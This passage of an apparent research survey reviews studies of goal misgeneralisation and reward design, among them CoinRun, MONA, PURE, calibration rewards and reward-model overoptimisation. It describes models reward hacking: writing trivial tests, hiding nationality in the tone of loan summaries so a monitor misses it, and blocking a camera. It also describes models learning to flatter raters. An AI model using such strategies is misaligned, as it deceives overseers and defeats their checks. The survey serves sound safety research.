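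Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may find a proxy easier to learn if it is denser than the intended goal. Picking up a key happens earlier than opening a chest, and in training every key led to a reward. But the keys may have mattered for another reason. Chests were plentiful, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open, and collecting every key was the right strategy. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping keys scarce and varying how long the agent has to wait between finding a key and opening a chest.

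### Different goals in the actor and the critic

The CoinRun agents had two outputs, an *actor* that chose actions and a *critic* that predicted future reward. The critic's predictions are the baseline for calculating each action's advantage, so one might expect the actor to pursue whatever the critic predicts will lead to high reward.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The predictions were much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no noticeable difference. They then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been. The actor reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

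The actor's goal is therefore best described as "move right", while the critic's predictions fit "get to the wall". A researcher who looked only at the critic would have expected the agent to stop. This is a reason to define learned goals by behaviour in new situations. It also shows that a part of the network that represents something like value does not necessarily determine what the agent does.

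Langosco and colleagues also propose a statistical test for whether an agent is still competently pursuing a goal. The test compares how likely the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how likely the path would be if it were following a fixed rule based on what is directly in front of it. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the probability was about 0.07. But the researchers generated these paths with simple programs rather than trained networks, and the test requires a list of possible goals, which is hard to write for a complex environment.

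### Examples instead of a reward

Goal misgeneralisation can occur without a reward. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model asked the user for their values before giving the answer.

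Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first", and Gopher did the latter.

The examples were in the prompt and did not change the network's parameters, so this was not training as the maze agents were trained. But the case is relevant to feedback frequency because a demonstration specifies every word of a correct response, which is about as dense as feedback can be. Ten demonstrations still left the goal ambiguous because none contained an expression without unknowns.

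### Training on the levels where an agent does worst

If a few unusual levels can correct an agent's goal, a developer might search for them automatically. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *distinguishing* if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can perform badly on the true goal there. In the cheese maze, these are mostly the levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

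Ordinary training maximises the average return over the training levels, so mistakes in rare levels reduce it only slightly. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum could produce this mouse. If 90% of levels are distinguishing once the mouse is in use, and running to the corner loses more than 0.8 in each, its average return will be more than 0.72 below the best possible. The paper's first theorem is that such a policy always exists if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the amount by which training may miss the optimum. The theorem doesn't cover how likely training is to find this policy, which depends on inductive bias.

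The proposed alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary chooses levels that maximise the agent's regret, and training tries to minimise that maximum. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary can keep giving it levels with the cheese elsewhere.

The second theorem guarantees that this works if the optimisation is good enough. Since the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal, with zero regret, on every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets in use. Measuring regret rather than low return matters because an adversary that looked for low returns could choose unsolvable levels, where the agent has nothing to learn.

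Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds: a maze with the cheese in the corner, a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and a version of the keys and chests game. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the corner maze and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. The required share depends on the environment, as 2% was enough in CoinRun.

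No practical adversary can search all levels, so the researchers used two approximations. One stores levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and returns to them during training. The other also makes small random changes to stored levels. In most cases, both methods trained the agent on distinguishing levels much more often than chance, and in the corner maze both taught the mouse to find the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. The method that edited levels, when given the exact regret, worked well in every environment at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tested.

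Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers computed by solving each maze. A more realistic estimate uses the best return an agent has achieved so far on the level. This estimate failed in the keys and chests game, where the method that edited levels did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels had only 3 chests, so agents rarely got a high return on them by chance. The estimated regret for these levels was therefore too low, and the adversary neglected them.

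The approach also assumes that the developer can create distinguishing levels and score them correctly. When none of the original levels were distinguishing, the approach worked only if the random edits could produce some, such as by moving the cheese out of the corner. In a maze, the correct score is obvious wherever the cheese is. But in the specification gaming described earlier, rare situations are often where the reward is wrong, and an adversary that searched for high regret under a wrong reward would train the agent to exploit that reward.

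### Predicting an agent's goal from its training history

When a reward fits several goals, a developer can't tell from the reward alone which one an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from the agent's training history. They trained agents in random eight-by-eight mazes, each containing an object with a certain colour and shape. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. Episodes ended after 200 steps if the agent had not reached the object.

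Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one for each red or black goal. They left out blue as a second colour because the network receives red and blue in equivalent ways. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

They tested each agent with every pair of 24 objects, including objects with a colour and shapes that it had never seen as goals. They ran 100 episodes in each of the resulting 276 test environments and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. Training had never required these agents to choose between objects.

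The choices were nevertheless consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young scored every object using the Elo system that ranks chess players, in which the difference between two scores determines the chance of choosing one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This average excludes near-ties and covers nearly 300 agents, including others that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. A simple ranking can therefore summarise an agent's behaviour towards unfamiliar pairs well, as the behavioural definition of a learned goal requires.

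On average, shape influenced these rankings more than colour, and the cross influenced them most. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence. In the earlier test with the yellow gem and the red line, colour had more influence than shape. The two results are compatible because the outcome depends on the particular shapes and colours as well as on the network, so neither shows that agents always generalise by shape or always by colour.

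Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, agents trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than agents trained only on a red cross. In these cases, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called *blocking*, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

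### The latent policy gradient method

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model of training that they call *latent policy gradients*. It describes an agent by ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is

v = φ · Sw

where φ marks which colour and shape the object has, and S is a matrix that determines how quickly training changes the value of each feature and how training on one feature affects others. An agent alone with an object of value v reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

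The model then simulates training by changing w to increase the probability of reaching the goal. It includes a bonus for randomness, with weight τ, that keeps the probability from approaching 1. If training continues until nothing changes, the goal's value becomes 1/τ. With the fitted τ of 0.698, this is 1.43, which means an 81% chance of reaching the goal. The value of any other object φ′ changes by

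Δv′ = (1/τ − v_g) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ_g) / (φ_g · SSᵀφ_g)

where φ_g marks the features of the goal and v_g is its value before the stage begins. The first factor is how much the agent still has to learn about the goal. The fraction is how similar the other object is to it.

The values below come from this formula, using the fitted similarities and starting from zero. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

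| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

After training on a red diamond, an agent already values a red cross at 0.60 because it is red. In the second stage, that value has to rise by only 0.83 to reach 1.43, and part of the increase goes to red, so the value of the cross shape ends up at 0.36 instead of 0.97. The agent is already fairly successful when this stage begins, so it has less to learn from the reward.

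The last row shows why old goals persist. Training on red crosses hardly changes the value of blue diamonds, because the maze contains no blue diamonds and the two objects have little in common. The blue diamond keeps a value of about 1.30, against 1.43 for the red cross. If this agent were offered both, it would choose the blue diamond in about 47% of the cases where it chose either one, even though its most recent training rewarded only red crosses.

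Brown and Young fitted a model with one set of 57 parameters to 298 agents, including those that trained with worthless objects in the maze. They measured error by how far the predicted frequencies of each outcome were from the observed ones, with 0 as a perfect score. Random guessing scored 0.368 and the model scored 0.151. The best possible result with a separate score for every object and every agent was 0.092, so the model closed almost four fifths of the gap between random guessing and that result, using only a description of the training. A version that used only the last goal scored 0.204, which confirms that earlier training mattered.

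A version that ignored the order of the goals scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. Order made a clear difference when goals shared a feature, but it explained little of the overall variation. The model also made useful predictions about a type of training it had not been fitted to. When its parameters were fitted only to agents with one goal, its error on agents with two goals was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for random guessing.

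These results support Geodesic's argument that tendencies acquired before a stage of training can determine what the agent learns from that stage. The results come from one type of network and one training algorithm, with only one random starting point for each training history. The model also assumes that the values of colours and shapes add up, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit goals such as honesty.

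### What remains untested about reward frequency

Langosco, Abdel Sadek, Brown and their colleagues varied the training environments much more than the timing of rewards. All of Brown and Young's agents received 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 on each step that didn't reach it. This frequent penalty was the same wherever the agent went, so it carried no information about which feature of the goal mattered. Differences between these agents cannot have come from reward frequency, and the evidence on frequency is indirect.

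A direct test in CoinRun could reward one group of agents only for reaching the coin and give another group an additional potential-based reward for getting closer to it. As in the corridor, the extra reward would fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of moving right while the coin stayed at the right-hand end. It might still affect which goal the agents learned by teaching them to move right before they had learned much about the coin. If Brown and Young's findings carry over, agents that already succeeded by moving right would then learn less about the coin. Moving the coin after training would show whether agents trained with the extra reward missed it more often.

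## Experiments on language models scored by step or by final result

Researchers have trained language models on the same tasks in two ways, scoring each step or scoring the final result. They have not yet made this comparison for agents in CoinRun. Most of the language model experiments measured whether the answers were correct. A few also examined how the model earned its score, which is better evidence of what it had learned to pursue.

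### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues trained language models on school arithmetic problems. One model learned by reinforcement based only on its final answers, and another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each got a little under a quarter of the answers wrong. But when people read the solutions that reached the right answer, they found faulty reasoning in about 20% of the first model's and about 11% of the second's. For example, a model might add two numbers that it should have multiplied and still be right because both are 2, and a score based only on the final answer would reward this as much as a sound solution.

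The two models differed in the form of their feedback as well as its frequency, since the second learned from demonstrations. Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, some on human labels for each step and others only on whether the final answer was correct. Both kinds greatly reduced reasoning errors. Those trained on final answers did so because they had learned to score steps much as people did. A reward model can therefore learn a good deal about steps from final answers, at least in short arithmetic problems where bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer.

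Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to harder competition problems. They used reward models to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. A reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. They did not use either model's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result concerns how well step labels train a reward model.

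Both papers measured correctness, so they do not show whether a model pursued sound solutions or high marks.

### How models exploit step scores

People cannot label every step while a model trains, so developers need automatic step scores. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main sources of these scores. Some developers train a reward model on human step labels. Others let the model continue from a partial solution several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This second method is cheaper but often produces worse labels.

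DeepSeek trained the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model it published in 2025, mainly with rule-based checks of final answers and format. It said it had not used a learned step scorer because steps are hard to define in general reasoning and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. It also reported that such a scorer leads to reward hacking and that retraining it to keep up takes extra resources. This is a developer's account of what worked, and DeepSeek did not publish a comparison showing how bad the hacking was.

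Cheng and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to the way training combines step scores. Their paper *Stop Summation* introduced PURE, a method that values a solution by its lowest remaining step score instead of the sum. Suppose a scorer gives a sound three-step solution 0.8 for each step. It gives a faulty solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, plus 0.9 for each of two added steps that restate the problem. Summing favors the faulty solution, 3.7 to 2.4, while taking the lowest score favors the sound one, 0.8 to 0.2.

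| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Faulty | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Faulty and padded | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

Summing the step scores gives the padded solution the highest score of the three. Using the minimum avoids this, because adding steps cannot raise the lowest score. In the experiments, training on sums collapsed almost at once. Training on minimums reached about the same accuracy as training on checked final answers, in roughly 30% of the training steps. Some reward hacking remained, and using the minimum also gives the model an incentive to write fewer steps, since each step is another chance of a low score. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems reduced the hacking further.

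### Limiting how far credit travels

Even an accurate step score can fail to prevent a scheme that spans several steps. Because a step's credit normally includes later rewards, training can reinforce an early step for making those rewards easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *multi-step reward hacking* when at least two steps are needed together and neither is enough alone. Their method, MONA, changes what each step gets credit for. For an action aᵢ in state sᵢ, the credit is

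Ordinary training: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᵀ⁻ⁱ r(s_T, a_T)

MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, given without seeing what actually follows. In practice the developer cuts each attempt into single steps, treats every step as an episode of its own, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm on the result.

Suppose a model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program, which is rewarded with the fraction of those tests it passes. A grader who checks only whether the tests are valid gives 0.1 to either thorough or trivial tests, since both are valid. The program passes six of the thorough tests or all ten of the trivial ones. Without discounting, ordinary training adds the two rewards and credits the test-writing step with 0.7 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial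 tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point with a causal diagram. An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward credited to that action. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA they stop at the current step, so the agent has an incentive to impress the overseer but none to prepare a later hack. The theorem describes what training rewards, so a model that already had a long-term goal from earlier training could still pursue it over many steps, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

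### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments that allowed a multi-step hack. Two of them used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps per episode. In these two, ordinary training and MONA used the same step rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward counted towards the first step's credit. The frequency of the rewards therefore cannot explain any difference in behaviour.

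The first environment was the test-writing task. A separate copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program's score was the fraction of tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. Training used 649 problems and evaluation used 500. Gemini could already solve such problems, so the prompt described it as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

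After about 500 updates, the ordinary model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used a list already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later in training, the program returned a constant. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

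MONA removed the reward for making tests trivial but did not reward thorough ones, because the grader ignored coverage. The better tests therefore probably reflect habits that Gemini had before this training. A model without such habits might still have written poor tests under the same rule.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one, so a model that used only the finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

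Ordinary training exceeded 0.4 while monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 1. Its summaries conveyed the applicant's nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary called her debt-to-income ratio very low. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the summary stressed how little money she had left. MONA reached about 0.4, and its summaries stayed neutral.

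Changing only the nationality also tested the learned goal, because it separated nationality from the rewarded decision. The two had always gone together in training. The ordinary model's decisions followed nationality and its score fell sharply, whereas MONA's score hardly changed.

One experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary model to hide its reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think Gemini was already disinclined to mention nationality, and that this shaped which strategies it tried.

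In the third environment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid, earning 1 per box and losing 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. The researchers varied how many future steps counted towards an action's credit. The agent did not learn to block the camera with MONA's horizon of one step, but it did with longer horizons. The overseer's approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended, so the overseer in effect knew the right answer. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent failed at the task more often, although with a somewhat longer horizon it could still perform well without blocking the camera.

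In another experiment, MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent learned to stop blocking it. MONA can therefore remove a hack that the agent has already found, as well as make one harder to discover.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer could estimate the value of a summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking whether the decision was correct. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this, the model again learned to hack the reward, by writing summaries whose tone steered the fixed copy towards the rewarded decision. Limiting credit to one step did not help, because the step's own score now depended on the final result.

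Developers can give feedback on every step by scoring each partial solution by how often it leads to a correct answer, but these scores still measure the outcome. If the final check has a flaw, a step that makes the flaw easier to exploit will get a high score. An overseer's approval avoids this problem only when it depends on whether the step looks sensible to the overseer, and it then reflects the overseer's mistakes.

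MONA can also reduce performance, because the agent learns only plans whose steps the overseer can recognise as useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which first looked like a blunder to top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In theory the loss can be zero, since approval that matches the optimal value function leads to an optimal policy. Approval that matches an expert's value function leads to a policy at least as good as the expert's. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying better monitoring before using MONA.

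The method does not prevent a hack that fits in one step. In the test-writing task, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected output. Developers have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge. Lengthening the horizon even slightly can also make the result much worse. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

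Farquhar and colleagues designed all three environments to contain a hack. In a fourth environment, they expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude across a series of auctions. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but ended up bidding competitively, as they did under MONA, so the environment could not be used to compare the methods. None of these experiments tested Redwood Research's prediction that MONA makes a model seek the return on each action.

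### Whether step scores repay their cost

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked how much accuracy step scores provide for the same computing budget. To calculate their main step reward, they cut each solution to a mathematics problem at five points and had the model continue from each cut four times. The share of correct continuations estimates the chance of success from that cut, and each segment's reward is the change in that chance. If the chance falls from 50% to 25% over a segment, the reward is −0.25. This method is close to the advantage-based step reward that Jia and colleagues proved safe.

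In the main comparison, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the step reward raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of the text the model generated. When both methods generated the same amount of text, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and the step reward made 50, and the step reward finished 14.3 points behind. Generating text in bulk is faster than training on it, so the gap was smaller at equal training time, at 7.8 points. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced that gap to 2.2 points. None of the four kinds of step reward in the study beat ordinary GRPO when given the same training time.

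The comparison used small models and measured accuracy, but two side results are more informative about behaviour. When Singh and colleagues gave the step reward a large weight in a separate experiment, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Throughout, the reward's updates still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of what would improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model was over-optimising the reward. A reward's updates can therefore point in the right direction at every checkpoint even when optimising that reward too strongly lowers accuracy.

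The other result came from the final-answer check. By default, the check accepted the last number in the text if it found no answer in a marked box. Over time, models trained with it stopped boxing their answers. A stricter check that accepted only boxed answers prevented this without lowering accuracy. The change was harmless here, but it shows that a model can lose a habit from earlier training when the reward does not require it.

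### Partial credit for a problem the model cannot solve

Step scores have a clearer advantage when a model almost never succeeds. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one competition problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The model initially found the answer, 117, in 3.9% of attempts. Training on the final answer alone raised the success rate to 10.2%. When a second language model also gave credit for reaching any of five intermediate results, with much more credit for later ones, the success rate rose to 92.2%.

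The researchers trained and tested the model on the same problem, and wrote the list of intermediate results from a known solution. The experiment shows that partial credit can lead a model to an answer it rarely finds by itself. It does not show that the model learned to solve such problems in general, or that anyone could devise equally good partial credit for thousands of problems.

Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer. When they then trained it with partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, which would have looked like steady progress to a developer watching only the reward. But the model never gave the correct answer in the evaluation.

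In a simpler task, a model had to produce an exact line from a film. One reward required an exact match, and the other was higher the fewer single-character changes were needed to turn the output into the line. Both were given once, at the end, so the second reward was finer but not more frequent. The finer reward raised a small model's success rate from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with 10% for the exact-match reward. But exact matching worked better for a version that was already fairly good at producing the line. Clay and colleagues think this is because the finer reward was already so high for near misses that it increased too little when the line was exactly right.

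### How well progress predicts success

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, studied partial credit for tasks on simulated websites, such as placing an order or updating a profile. Their agent was a network with under 10 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. They turned each task into a list of necessary conditions, such as a form field holding a valid value, and checked these in the website's database. At each step the agent earned half of any increase in the weighted share of conditions met, and lost half of any decrease. It earned a reward of 1 for completing the task.

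Adding this progress reward to the reward for completion increased success on new simulated websites from 42.6% to 58.7%. On three outside benchmarks, it raised success by 4 to 7 percentage points, although the uncertainty ranges overlap on one of them, WebArena.

The researchers then compared three measures of progress on attempts by partly trained agents. Progress measured by checking the database tracked final success well, so a score of 0.7 meant roughly a 70% chance of completing the task. A measure that counted visible changes, such as clicks and edits, gave high scores to many attempts that failed. A language model that judged progress from the displayed page did better than counting changes, but it also overestimated progress when the page looked right and the database was wrong. All three measures can give a score at every step, so the differences came from what they measured.

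This comparison scored attempts that agents had already made. An agent trained to maximise the judge's score would have a reason to seek out pages that look right, which could make the judge less reliable than these results suggest. The database reward has a smaller weakness. The agent keeps its progress reward when the episode ends, so if it starts with no conditions met, reaches 80% of them and then fails, it still earns 0.4 before step penalties. Completing the task earns 1.5, so an agent that can finish gets more reward by doing so, but a weak agent may get most of its reward from partial attempts.

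In a 2026 comparison on coding tasks, models began hacking their tests slightly later under partial credit than under all-or-nothing scoring. The difference was not statistically significant, and hacking ended at a similar level under both.

### Marks that reward guessing

The way a final-result score treats errors can also change a model's behaviour. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that language models confidently state falsehoods partly because most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it admits uncertainty, so it should always guess to maximise its score.

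They propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Guessing at 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. At 90% confidence it expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer.

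Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss the benchmarks developers use to compare models, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. Suppose a model being trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at a hard question. It guesses correctly once, guesses wrongly four times, and answers "I don't know" three times.

| Attempts | Right-or-wrong reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
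| 1 right answer | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.44 |
| 3 of "I don't know" | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.83 |
| 4 wrong answers | 0 | −0.38 | −3 | −0.98 |

Right-or-wrong marking discourages honest abstention exactly as much as false answers, and it strongly reinforces lucky guesses. Adding a penalty for false answers makes them less likely and abstention more likely. Both rules give one score at the end of each attempt. Grading every step would leave the incentive to guess in place if admitting uncertainty still earned nothing.

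A threshold tells a model when to answer, but not how to report its confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with each answer, and trained them on the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from what happened. A model with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.09 if it states 30% confidence, and −0.4 if it claims to be certain. In general, stating the true probability p is best and gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

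Both terms are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the result holds for a class of bounded scoring rules, but it can fail for the logarithmic score, which has no limit on its penalty. With that score, a model with a 20% chance of being right would get an average total reward of about −0.3 even if it stated 20% confidence, but it would get 0 for a wrong answer with zero confidence.

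In these experiments, ordinary right-or-wrong training made models' stated confidence less accurate. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after training with the calibration reward, while accuracy was nearly the same. The calibration reward also improved calibration on types of question not seen in training, although the gap there was larger than on HotpotQA.

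## Experiments on language models trained on ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

Some requests, such as writing a letter of condolence or giving advice on leaving a job, have no answer key. To train language models on them, developers rely on people's judgements of finished responses or on example responses that people wrote. This feedback reflects people's tastes and mistakes as well as their knowledge, and training can reinforce all three.

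### How comparisons become a reward model

Raters usually read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single number, learns from these choices. The standard method applies the formula that Jeon and colleagues used to a choice between two options. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, it assumes

P(raters prefer A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

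and adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy normally gets one score per finished response, so this is outcome feedback with a learned judge.

Raters' slight preferences can greatly change a model's behavior. Suppose raters choose a flattering response over an otherwise equal plain one 56% of the time. The best-fitting difference between the two responses' scores is then log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24 points. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from the original model. If this penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattering by exp(0.24/0.1), which is about 11. A model that originally flattered in half of its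 responses would then do so in about 92% of them. More ratings would make the 56% estimate more precise but would not remove the incentive to flatter.

### Quality that rises and then falls

A reward model makes errors, and a policy that maximises its score will tend to exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this harms performance. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

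They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to each response. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed

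Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where R is 0 for the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and is back where it started about 2.7 times as far out. The proxy score kept rising well past the peak, so it gave no warning.

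Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 (d of about 2.4), and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000 (d of about 3.2). The gold score declined more slowly with larger proxy models. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Larger policies did not exploit the proxy more, unlike Pan and colleagues' agents, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

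They attribute most of the decline to features that indicate quality only in the responses the reward model was trained on. For example, if the longer answer was always better in the comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will write longer and longer answers. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments.

Fresh comparisons should help with this problem, since raters would see the overlong answers and reject them. If a developer retrains the reward model k times, at equal distances along the way, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a final gold score of

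R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance where the gold score from a single round peaks, four rounds would give about 2.4 times that score. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances add up. It must fail when the number of rounds, k, is very large, because each round then covers a short distance, where the formula breaks down. Still, the prediction agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's finding that revising a proxy during optimization can help.

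Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the earlier formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more heavily on length, and correcting for length during training did not prevent quality from declining.

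Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most roughly

σ √(2 · min(K, log(pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, K the limit on the KL divergence, σ the spread of quality among responses, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimising beyond K = log(pM) risks exploiting the proxy's errors. If p is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit on the gain by only 41%. A law of this form fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

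In all these experiments, a model served as the judge of what counted as good. The experiments therefore measure how much worse results get when a reward model imitates that judge imperfectly, but they don't account for the judge's own mistakes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### What raters prefer

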